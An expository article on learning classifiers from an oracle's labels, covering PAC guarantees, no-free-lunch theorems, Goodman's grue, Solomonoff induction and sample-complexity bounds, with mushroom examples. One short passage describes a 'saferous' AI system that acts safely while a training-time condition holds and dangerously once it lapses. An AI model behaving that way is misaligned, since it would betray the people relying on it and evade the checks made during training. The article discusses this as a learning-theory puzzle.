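# Learning a classifier from an oracle's labels, and what agreement on the training examples guarantees

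## The oracle, the labelling function and what counts as close

Supervised classification is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. A spam filter, for instance, can learn from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The program gets a finite list of inputs and their labels, but not the rule behind the labels. From this list it has to produce its own rule, called a classifier, for inputs that nobody has labelled yet.

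The task is easiest to reason about as an approximation problem. An unknown function maps inputs to labels. An *oracle*, meaning whatever supplies the labels, labels a limited number of inputs according to that function, and the learner has to return a function close to the unknown one. In Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the oracle could be a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system. It can also be an instrument or another model.

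Much of this framing goes back to two papers. Bernoulli's theorem guarantees that the frequency of a single event in repeated trials approaches the event's probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this happens for a whole class of events together, with all the frequencies measured on one sample. (They had a draft of the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968.) Their theorems are about events, not labels, but they can be applied to classifiers by taking, for each candidate classifier, the event that it gets the next input wrong. The frequency of that event in the sample is the classifier's error on the examples, and its probability is the error to expect later. Valiant, who came from computer science, asked which recognition programs a machine could acquire in a feasible number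 of steps without anyone programming them, if it only had to come close, and only with high probability.

### Ten features and an expert

Suppose someone wants a program that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms. She describes each mushroom by answering ten yes/no questions, such as whether it smells foul and whether it has a ring on the stalk, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. The oracle is a mushroom expert who then labels each specimen edible or poisonous.

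*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the standard definitions with papayas, and they apply equally to mushrooms. An *input* x is one of the 1,024 descriptions, and its *label* is "edible" or "poisonous". The *labelling function* f maps each description to the label the expert gives it. For now, assume that such a function exists, so that two mushrooms with the same description always get the same label. The *input distribution* D assigns each description the probability that the next mushroom fits it. The learner has no access to f or D except through a *training sample*, which is a finite number of descriptions drawn from D, each with the expert's label.

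A *hypothesis* h is a candidate classifier, so it is also a function from the 1,024 descriptions to the two labels. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of candidates from which the learner may choose, and the learner must fix it before looking at the sample. A small example is the class of rules that look at only one feature, such as "poisonous exactly when the smell is foul" and "poisonous exactly when the smell is not foul". With two rules for each of the ten features, this H has 20 members. Here is an invented training sample of four mushrooms, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

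| | Foul smell | Green spores | Ring | Bruises | Narrow gills | White gills | Scaly cap | Bulbous base | In woodland | In clusters | Expert's label | Rules still consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | poisonous | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | edible | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | poisonous | 3 |
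| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | edible | 3 |

The *training error* of a hypothesis is the share of training examples on which it disagrees with the given labels. The rule "poisonous exactly when there is a ring" gets mushrooms 2 and 3 wrong, so its training error is 50%. A *consistent* hypothesis has a training error of zero, and the *version space* is the set of all consistent hypotheses in H. The first mushroom eliminates half of the 20 candidates, because for each feature exactly one of the two rules gives the right answer. Three rules remain after the third mushroom, and the fourth eliminates none of them, so the final version space contains these rules: poisonous when the smell is foul, poisonous when the flesh bruises, and poisonous when the cap is not scaly.

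The *true error* of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) for a fresh input x drawn from D. This is the error that matters to someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom. The learner can calculate the training error but not the true error, which depends on both D and f.

Nothing so far guarantees that any of the 20 rules is right. The setting is *realisable* if some hypothesis in H matches the labels perfectly, and *agnostic* if we don't assume that one does. Single-feature rules seem very unlikely to work for real mushrooms. The best-known data set on the subject is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), which has 8,124 records based on a field guide. Its notes repeat the guide's warning that no simple rule determines edibility.

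### Closeness depends on which inputs turn up

The true error measures the distance between two functions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, writes it as a distance between two sets, here the mushrooms that f labels poisonous and those that h labels poisonous. This distance is the total probability, under D, of the inputs that lie in one set but not the other.

A classifier can therefore be very close to f, by the usual standard, and still be wrong on half of all possible descriptions. Half of the 1,024 descriptions include green spores. Suppose green-spored mushrooms make up 1% of what grows in a certain wood, and a classifier is right on every description without green spores and wrong on every description with them. Its true error in that wood is 1%. In a meadow where 30% of the mushrooms have green spores, the same classifier has a true error of 30% against the same f.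 If a description has probability zero under D, a classifier's answer on it does not affect its true error.

The real data contain a similar case. The notes to Georgetown University's *Mushroom Database*, a teaching version of the data, list some very short rules. The first uses only smell: a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell. This rule is 98.52% accurate and misses 120 poisonous mushrooms, which is consistent with a count over the full 8,124 records. Adding a second clause, which also rejects every mushroom with a green spore print, cuts the misses to 48. The smell rule had therefore classified 72 mushrooms with green spore prints as edible, and all 72 were poisonous. The accuracy figure alone does not show that the errors are clustered in this way.

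An error rate therefore means little without a stated distribution. An error rate of one per cent here means that the classifier mislabels one per cent of the mushrooms that come up in this wood, with each kind counted as often as it comes up.

### Independent draws from one distribution

The learner can learn about D from a sample only if the sample is related to D. The usual assumption is that the training inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same D and none depends on the others. Theorems about future error generally also assume that future inputs come from D.

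How reasonable it is to treat the examples as random draws depends on how they were collected. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, consider this safe for a large collection of handwritten digits by many different people, but not for drug discovery. Testing a chemical compound is expensive, so chemists test only a few, carefully chosen compounds, which are nothing like a random draw. A mushroom collector's sample can have similar problems. Twenty specimens from a single clump are closer to one independent example than to twenty, and mushrooms picked in October may be a poor guide to those found in May. The UCI records are not a random sample from any wood either, because they describe hypothetical specimens of 23 species, derived from a book.

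Even when the assumption holds, a sample can be misleading by chance. If 10% of the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, a random sample of 20 contains no poisonous one with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even a well-designed learner could conclude from such a sample that every mushroom is edible. Guarantees in this field therefore allow a true error of up to ε, and a probability of up to δ that the sample was misleading and the guarantee fails. This is why they are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, guarantees.

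Valiant's definition was stricter in one respect. The learned program could miss some true cases of the concept, but it could never answer yes when the correct answer was no. If the concept were "edible", the program might reject a few edible mushrooms but would never accept an inedible one. Valiant required this only because the classes in the paper allowed it, and mentioned that errors in both directions might be acceptable elsewhere. The later standard definition counts both kinds of error together.

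### An oracle that labels and an oracle that answers

The expert in the example labels whatever comes out of the wood. One could also let the learner put questions: "Suppose a mushroom smells foul, does not bruise and has a scaly cap. Is it poisonous?" These are two different sources of information, and Valiant kept them apart as two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example of the concept. ORACLE takes a case that the learner has chosen and returns yes or no. (Only the second bore the name "oracle" there; Angluin uses the word for both, and calls the first a sampling oracle and a question of the second kind a membership query.)

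A learner can gain a lot from a well-chosen question. Three rules fit all four training mushrooms above. If the expert answers "poisonous" to the question just quoted, only the smell rule is left, whereas the learner had learned nothing from the fourth random mushroom.

Asking questions does not always help the learner much. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 descriptions is poisonous and the learner has to find it by asking about one description at a time. Angluin shows that this takes 1,023 questions in the worst case, since each "no" eliminates only one candidate. The learner needs far fewer labels if it sees random examples and only has to be approximately right. For fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number of questions roughly doubles with every feature added. If the poisonous description appears in the sample, the learner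 has found it. If it does not appear in a fair-sized sample, it is probably rare, and missing it adds little to the true error. Fewer labels are enough because this definition of closeness tolerates rare errors, even when the error is calling a poisonous mushroom safe.

Letting a program choose which examples to ask about also creates a practical problem. Angluin points out that to get a doctor's opinion on a tumour with certain features, the program would have to produce a convincing X-ray of it. A mushroom expert might have no sensible answer about a combination of ten features that no mushroom has. Learning by asking has its own literature, but from here on the oracle labels random examples unless otherwise stated.

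### When the description does not settle the label

So far we have assumed that two mushrooms with the same description always have the same label. But with only ten features, an edible species may well share all ten with a poisonous one, and then no function of the description is right every time. The expert may also mislabel a mushroom now and then. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat overlapping classes and wrong labels together, because both affect the learner only through η(x), the probability that a mushroom with description x is labelled "poisonous". If η(x) is 0 or 1, the description determines the label, and if it is 0.5, the description doesn't help predict the label at all.

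The true error is now the probability that h(x) differs from the label y when the description x and y are drawn together from a joint distribution. The best possible classifier, called the *Bayes classifier*, picks the likelier label for each description and replaces f as the target to approximate. It errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) at each x. The average of that probability over D is the *Bayes error*, the lowest true error that any classifier using these features can have. For example, suppose 3% of mushrooms have a description with η = 0.3, another 2% have a description with η = 0.5, and the description determines the label for the rest. The Bayes error is 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.019, or 1.9%. Mushrooms that share a description may still differ in ways it doesn't record, and an eleventh feature that told them apart would lower the Bayes error.

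In the agnostic setting, the lowest achievable error is unknown, so we can't guarantee that the learner's true error will be small. *Understanding Machine Learning* instead requires the learner to get within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in H, however large that error is.

The Bayes error is hard to measure. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, start from a method in which many people label each input, their votes give an estimate of η, and min(η, 1 − η) is averaged over the inputs. On 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with around 50 human labels per image, the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing classifier on a two-class version of the task, even though no classifier can have an error below the Bayes error. This happened because the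 later labellers saw only pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and were less sure of the class, whereas the original labels came largely from web searches for the class name, made before the pictures were shrunk. So η depends on who labels the inputs and what they can see, and the Bayes error for one labelling process may not hold for another.

### What the designer wants, what the oracle answers, what the learner returns

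Let w be the function that gives the labels the designer wants, f the function that the oracle's answers follow, and h the function that the learner returns. Training compares h with f and does not involve w, so h can be close to f without being correct. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, states explicitly that the problem of learning is to predict the response of a "supervisor", who may even answer partly at random.

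In the UCI mushroom data set, f and w can differ even though nobody has made a mistake. The field guide lists some species as of unknown edibility and not recommended, and the data set merges these with the poisonous ones, so the label "poisonous" means "poisonous or of unknown edibility". That may suit a forager, but a toxicologist looking for poisons wants a label that covers only the poisonous species. Suppose 5% of the mushrooms in some wood are labelled poisonous but are in fact harmless, and the other labels are right. A classifier within 1% of f is then between 4% and 6% away from the toxicologist's w. In general, the distance from h to w is at most the distance from h to f plus the distance from f to w, because h can differ from w on an input only if h differs from f there or f differs from w. More training data can reduce the distance from h to f, but not the distance from f to w.

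Even a perfect f may not be safe to act on, because the true error, as defined here, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The Bayes classifier labels a description with η = 0.3 edible, since that is the likelier label, but a mushroom with a 30% chance of being poisonous isn't safe to eat. A designer who thinks it is worse to call a poisonous mushroom edible than the reverse has to give that mistake more weight, which changes the function to aim for.

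The gap between f and w can do more harm outside mycology. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the use of healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care, so a classifier that reproduced the cost labels perfectly would have understated their needs. Some tasks may not have a single w. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) allow the true label to vary between annotators on matters such as hate speech, where careful people can disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the target for subjective tasks as the label that a stated adjudication procedure would assign. Treating that label as an objective fact requires the further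 assumption that the procedure captures that fact.

Writers on AI safety make a similar three-way distinction. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a first post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Analytics India Magazine reports that they separate the "ideal specification" (the wishes) from the "design specification" (the blueprint used to build the system) and the "revealed specification" (the system's behaviour). These correspond only loosely to w, f and h, since a blueprint covers more than a set of labels.

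To find out how far f is from w, someone has to look at individual cases with w in mind. The data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) tried to "poke holes" in their label definitions by searching for cases that a definition put in the wrong class, according to their own understanding of the problem. For the mushrooms, that would mean having a laboratory test some of the specimens labelled "poisonous". Another thousand labels from the same expert would not help, because they would also follow f.

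## Why a perfect fit to the training examples guarantees nothing by itself

Suppose the collector continues until the expert has labelled 100 different descriptions, and the learner may now choose any function, not just one of the 20 single-feature rules. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label the 1,024 descriptions. The sample fixes 100 of the labels and leaves the other 924 open, so 2⁹²⁴ functions agree with all the expert's labels. Zero training error means only that the learner has returned one of these functions.

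For any unlabelled description, the functions that fit the examples can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that description. Exactly half of them, 2⁹²³, therefore label it "edible". More examples reduce the number of functions that fit, but the split on any unlabelled description stays even. After 1,023 labels, two functions remain, one for each possible label of the last description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and for any unlabelled input, each possible label is assigned by kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

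Suppose a classifier fits the training examples perfectly. By the same count, one of the possible true functions agrees with it on all 924 unseen descriptions, and another disagrees with it on all of them. More than 99% of the possible true functions disagree with it on between 45% and 55% of the unseen descriptions, about as often as they would disagree with random guesses.

### A table that fits everything

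The simplest program with a perfect fit is a lookup table that stores the 100 descriptions with their labels and answers "edible" to anything else. Its training error would be zero even if the expert had tossed a coin to label each mushroom, so its perfect fit is no evidence about mushrooms. The labels have no effect on the table's answers for new descriptions.

The table may still have a low true error. If the 100 stored descriptions cover 97% of the mushrooms in the wood, the table misclassifies at most 3% of them. Such coverage is conceivable with ten features, but with 40 there are about a trillion possible descriptions, so a table of past cases will usually be of little help.

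Some respectable methods also reach zero training error automatically. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new mushroom the label of the most similar training example, so it is always right on the training examples (provided that no description carries two labels). Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that the rule typically overfits dramatically, meaning that it does far worse on new inputs than on the training examples. Unlike the table, it extrapolates, by assuming that similar mushrooms have similar labels, but its zero training error doesn't test that assumption.

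### The no-free-lunch theorem

Theorem 5.1 in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook shows that no learner can avoid this problem in every case. Let A be any procedure that turns m labelled examples into a classifier, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D and a labelling function f, with every label correct according to f, for which A's classifier has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, and the proof's steps are easy to follow with m = 100.

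There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to label any 200 of the 1,024 descriptions. In a wood where only these 200 occur, all equally often, a sample of 100 mushrooms covers at most 100 descriptions, so at least half of the wood remains unseen. For each unseen description, we can pair up the labellings that differ only there. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training sample, so A returns the same classifier for both, and that classifier is wrong about the unseen description under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, A therefore errs on each unseen description half the time. Since the unseen descriptions make up at least half of the wood, A's average true error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

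If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, some labelling gives A an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the f of the theorem. Let p be the probability that A's error on f exceeds 1/8. No error exceeds 1, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The constants understate the learner's error. Because random draws can repeat, 100 draws from 200 equally common descriptions cover only about 39% of them on average, so the average error in this wood is at least 30%.

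For each learner, the theorem gives a wood in which that learner does badly but some other learner would do perfectly, for instance one that ignores the sample and always returns f. The bad wood can differ from learner to learner, so the theorem doesn't predict that the collector's program will fail where she lives. It does mean that with 511 examples or fewer, no procedure can guarantee low error in every possible wood. Restricting the hypothesis class makes guarantees possible, but a guarantee of low error then depends on the class containing a good function.

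### Wolpert's average

David Wolpert published a different no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's restatement, every learner has an average error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside the training sample, whatever the input distribution, when the average counts all possible labelling functions equally.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is true both of a rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today and of one that predicts the opposite.

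Wolpert's theorem is that all learners tie when all functions are weighted equally. The textbook theorem needs no weighting, and it allows one learner to be better than another in most of the situations people care about. The two theorems also measure error differently, since the textbook counts inputs that were in the sample and Wolpert leaves them out. In the mushroom example, if all 1,024 descriptions are equally common, the two expected errors can differ by up to 100/1,024, or about ten percentage points. With 40 yes/no features and a million examples, and all descriptions again equally common, the difference is at most about one in a million.

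Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners, tests each on examples held back from its training and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation would pick the one that does worst. According to Wolpert, neither has more formal justification than the other. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) repeats the point with two scientists who choose from the same fixed set of algorithms in different ways. Each scientist's way of choosing is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies to both, and we have no basis in advance for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

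### Hume's problem and Goodman's

David Hume raised the philosophical version of this problem in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. Experience doesn't either, because "it has always worked so far" is itself an argument from the past to the future, which is the kind of argument that needs justifying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of this dilemma, since the theorems show that there are logically possible situations in which a given learner fails. The theorems don't address the second half, which concerns defending a method by its past success.

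Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1950s that even someone who is sure that past patterns will continue has to decide which ones. His example was "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but expecting later ones to be grue means expecting them to be blue.

The same trick works on mushrooms. Call a mushroom "edisonous" if it is edible and picked before 1 November, or poisonous and picked later. In a sample gathered in October, every edible mushroom is edisonous too. Someone who concludes that mushrooms without a foul smell are edisonous has a rule that fits the sample perfectly, but following it in November will poison them. "Edisonous" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but "edible" would seem just as contrived to someone brought up on "edisonous" and its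 opposite, "poisible": it means edisonous before November and poisible afterwards.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a numerical example. Inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, arithmetic is modulo 19, and the training examples are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x and expect f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three examples, and it gives f(0) = 9. Preferring functions from small classes does not rule out the second function, because the class of functions of the form ax + b and the class of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have 361 members. We would still need a reason to choose one class over the other.

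They also apply the puzzle to AI safety, using the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, a safe system and a saferous one fit the training examples equally well, but the saferous one becomes dangerous when the condition lapses.

### What the theorems show

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a procedure for learning a classifier from examples has to prefer some functions to others that fit just as well, and that it will do badly where this preference, its *inductive bias*, is wrong. Wolpert goes further and argues that users have no formal justification for a learner unless they show that the world suits it.

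Critics soon objected that the result depends entirely on weighting every labelling function equally. This weighting amounts to supposing that the expert labels each description by tossing a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 described this assumption as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert defended the equal weighting as the average case, because other weightings favour a given learner as often as they count against it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the equal weighting from functions to weightings of functions, where Wolpert still has to justify it. They also see no reason to believe that there is an objective probability distribution over learning problems.

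That seems right about the tie between learners, but it doesn't refute the textbook theorem, since that theorem doesn't use a weighting.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that we think of many standard learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that expresses the user's assumptions. One can then ask how well a method does with the class it has been given. With enough independent examples, picking the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes gets close to the lowest true error in the class, while picking the one with the most mistakes gets close to the highest. In this sense the sensible method provably beats its opposite. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's tie, because if the labels were coin tosses, the best and worst hypotheses in a modest class would both be wrong about half the time, and the two methods would do about equally well. The proposal can't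 justify the choice of class, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this question leads back to Hume.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, try to explain how the real world differs from one where coin tosses set the labels. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Writing out a label for each of the 1,024 descriptions takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one labelling in 10²⁹ can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than that, so an average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over patternless ones. Real labels have patterns. For example, the smell rule for the UCI mushrooms gets nearly all the records right in a dozen or so words.

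They tested this on other data by using trained classifiers to compress labels. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. Describing the classifier takes additional bits. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random. They also proved, as a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, that on random labels a classifier whose description is short compared with the list of labels almost certainly can't do much better than guessing, even on its training examples. The lookup table fits the coin tosses perfectly only because its description includes all 100 results.

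This is good evidence that the uniform average doesn't describe any data set people work with. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner with a preference for simple functions can do well across many fields, and they find such a preference in neural networks. This doesn't fully answer Hume, though, because the fact that past data sets were compressible doesn't guarantee that future ones will be.

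Ebtekar and colleagues make the gap precise by applying the counting argument a second time. If the collector knows the complete labelling in each of 50 woods and has to learn which labelling comes next in a 51st, all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings of the new wood are consistent with the first 50, and each has the same number of possible continuations. Evolution does not remove the need for a bias at the start. They imagine creatures that each compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survive a day only if they return the number they were shown. If the initial population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days with three different numbers do no better than chance when a new number comes up on the fourth, and 18 in 19 of them die.

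### Universal induction as a reply

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a bias that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The learner uses every program that reads a mushroom's description, along with the earlier examples, and returns a probability of "poisonous". Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities, and after each label it shifts weight towards the programs that gave that label a high probability.

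The mixture is attractive because a short proof bounds its mistakes. The *log loss* of a prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave the correct label, so a coin-toss prediction has a loss of one bit. If a program has starting weight w, the mixture gives any sequence of labels at least w times the probability that the program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w), however long the sequence is. If some 30-bit program labels every mushroom correctly and with certainty, the mixture's total loss is at most 30 bits. Each mistake adds at least one bit, so the mixture makes at most 30 mistakes in total.

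A program's length depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any function short. Ebtekar and colleagues respond to this old objection by giving the programs access to everything the learner already has, such as field guides, software and earlier data. A program is then short if it is easy to put together from that material, so they describe the bias as one towards what is *accessible* rather than what is simple. Their main theorem is that, up to a constant, any rival's advantage over the mixture is at most the information about the labels that the rival's code contains and the learner's background does not. A program containing the expert's future answers would beat the mixture, but nobody is in a position to write it. They concede that the mixture may predict badly, but claim that no method anyone could really use would do much better.

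This is a cleverer reply to the no-free-lunch theorems than an appeal to the simplicity of nature, because it assumes nothing about mushrooms, though it does assume that the people who design the rivals are computable. It is less clear how much the reply helps somebody who has a fitted classifier.

No computer can run the mixture. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a label to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Another program can compute this sequence and predict it perfectly, while the first predictor loses at least one bit at every step. Every runnable approximation to the mixture therefore lacks the guarantee that made the mixture attractive. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and offer the mixture as an ideal,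 with preliminary evidence that modern AI systems come near it. Sterkenburg had already objected that any runnable method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of the underlying machine, so the advice to approximate it gives no reason to prefer one method over another. Adding background knowledge narrows the choice of machine but still doesn't determine which approximation to build.

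The guarantee is also about log loss, but a forager cares whether each guess is right or wrong. The limit of 30 mistakes held because one program was perfect. When no accessible program is perfect, that limit can fail. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the mixture's best guess is wrong every time, even though one of the two constant guesses, "always edible" or "always poisonous", would be right at least half the time. The sequence is unnatural, as they note, and they leave a general bound for other kinds of error to future work.

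The guarantee can also be empty when the sample is small, even if it is impressive over a large one. Tossing a coin for each of 100 mushrooms gives a loss of 100 bits. If the shortest good program takes 150 bits, the guarantee allows a loss of 150 bits on those same mushrooms, which is worse than tossing a coin.

"Edisonous" survives too. Suppose the exception for mushrooms picked from 1 November onwards adds ten bits to a program, so that the version with the exception starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the plain one. Both versions make identical predictions in October, so fitting any number of October mushrooms perfectly leaves that ratio unchanged. When November comes, the learner still favours the plain rule by 1,024 to 1, as it did before seeing any mushrooms.

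## Working out how many labelled examples are enough

Guarantees become possible once the collector restricts which rules the learner may return. Suppose that, before picking any mushrooms, she limits it to *conjunctions*, which are rules that classify a mushroom as poisonous exactly when it meets every requirement on a list, such as "foul smell and no scales on the cap". For each feature, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or leave the feature out, so ten features give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. Assume for now that the setting is realisable, meaning that one of these conjunctions always agrees with the expert.

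The collector will accept a true error of up to 5% (ε = 0.05) and a 1% risk that a misleading sample leaves her with a higher error (δ = 0.01). The number of labelled examples she needs to meet both limits is the *sample complexity* of her problem.

### How long a bad rule survives

A single conjunction whose true error is above 5% agrees with the expert about a random mushroom with probability below 0.95. The draws are independent, so it agrees about all m mushrooms with probability below 0.95ᵐ, which is about one in nine million for m = 312. In general, if the true error is above ε, the bound is (1 − ε)ᵐ.

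This figure applies to a conjunction that someone names before seeing the sample. The learner chooses after seeing the sample, from the conjunctions that fit it, and with tens of thousands of bad candidates, at least one is much more likely to fit by chance. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. At most 59,049 conjunctions are bad, so the probability that any bad one fits all 312 mushrooms is at most 59,049 × 0.95³¹², or about 0.7%.

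To get a formula for m, replace 1 − ε with the slightly larger e^(−ε). The probability that some bad hypothesis survives is then at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the conjunctions, (10.986 + 4.605) / 0.05 is about 311.8, so 312 examples are enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives this proof, which dates from 1987, for any procedure that always returns a consistent hypothesis.

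The proof doesn't use the assumption that one of the conjunctions is perfect. That assumption only ensures that the learner will find a conjunction that fits. Without it, the learner may well find none, but the chance that a bad conjunction fits all 312 mushrooms is still below 1%.

The formula can also be used to calculate the maximum error from a sample already collected. If a conjunction fits 100 random mushrooms, then ε = 15.59/100, so the collector can claim a true error of at most 15.6%, with the same 1% risk of being wrong. If the learner could have returned any function, the same calculation gives a maximum error of 714%. A bound like this, which guarantees nothing better than guessing, is called a *vacuous bound*.

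### What a larger class costs

The table gives the number of examples for four classes, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 throughout. It also gives the numbers for a collector who records 40 features instead of ten.

| Rules the learner may return | Number of rules, 10 features | Examples | Number of rules, 40 features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules using one feature | 20 | 153 | 80 | 180 |
| Any function of three features | at most 30,720 | 299 | at most 2,529,280 | 387 |
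| Conjunctions | 59,049 | 312 | about 10¹⁹ | 971 |
| Any function | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,288 | 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ | about 15 trillion |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. There are almost 3,000 times as many conjunctions as one-feature rules, but they need only about twice as many examples. The class of all functions, however, is so large that even the logarithm of its size is too large to be practical.

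With only 1,024 possible descriptions, the formula's figure of 14,288 examples is more than the learner needs, but not hugely more. If all the descriptions were equally common, a sample of that size would contain every one with a probability of more than 99.9%, and the lookup table from earlier would do just as well. But suppose one description accounts for 73% of the mushrooms in a wood and the other 1,023 share the remaining 27% equally. If the expert's labels follow no pattern, any learner has to guess about descriptions it hasn't seen, and its average error stays above 5% until it has seen about 3,760 mushrooms.

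So an unrestricted learner gets its guarantee by seeing nearly every possible description, whereas a learner restricted to conjunctions gets one by fitting labels that it could easily have failed to fit. If the expert had labelled 312 different descriptions by tossing a coin, the probability that at least one conjunction would fit all the labels would be less than one in 10⁸⁹, but some unrestricted function would always fit them.

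Goldberg and colleagues connect this to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If the learner can write every rule in its class with ℓ bits, the class has at most 2^ℓ members, and ℓ ln 2 can replace ln|H| in the formula. At an error of 5%, each extra bit requires about 14 more labelled mushrooms. Writing down a conjunction takes 16 bits, while an arbitrary function takes 1,024.

The theorem's guarantee depends on how many rules there are, not on whether anyone would find them simple. A list of 59,049 functions drawn at random would get the same guarantee, as would 59,049 rules about "edisonous" mushrooms, though probably nothing on the random list would fit the labelled examples.

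### When no rule in the class is perfect

Given the field guide's warning about simple rules, the collector shouldn't count on finding a perfect conjunction. In the agnostic setting, she can't throw out a rule after its first mistake, because she might throw out all of them. She can instead choose the conjunction with the lowest training error. For that to work, each rule's training error has to be a good estimate of its true error, including for the rule that happens to look best.

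Hoeffding's inequality gives the guarantee for one rule. If the rule is fixed in advance, its training error on m independent examples differs from its true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound extends this to the whole class, and the probability that any rule's training error is off by more than ε is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

For the conjunctions, this comes to about 3,257 examples. With that many, the training error is close to the true error for every hypothesis in the class at once, a property called *uniform convergence*.

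With 3,257 examples, the conjunction that the learner picks can still be up to 10 percentage points worse than the best one, because its training error may be 5 points too low and the best conjunction's may be 5 points too high. To get within 5 points of the best, the collector needs every training error to be within 2.5 points of the true error, which takes 13,028 examples. Even then, if the best conjunction misclassifies 20% of mushrooms, the learner's conjunction is only guaranteed a true error of at most 25%.

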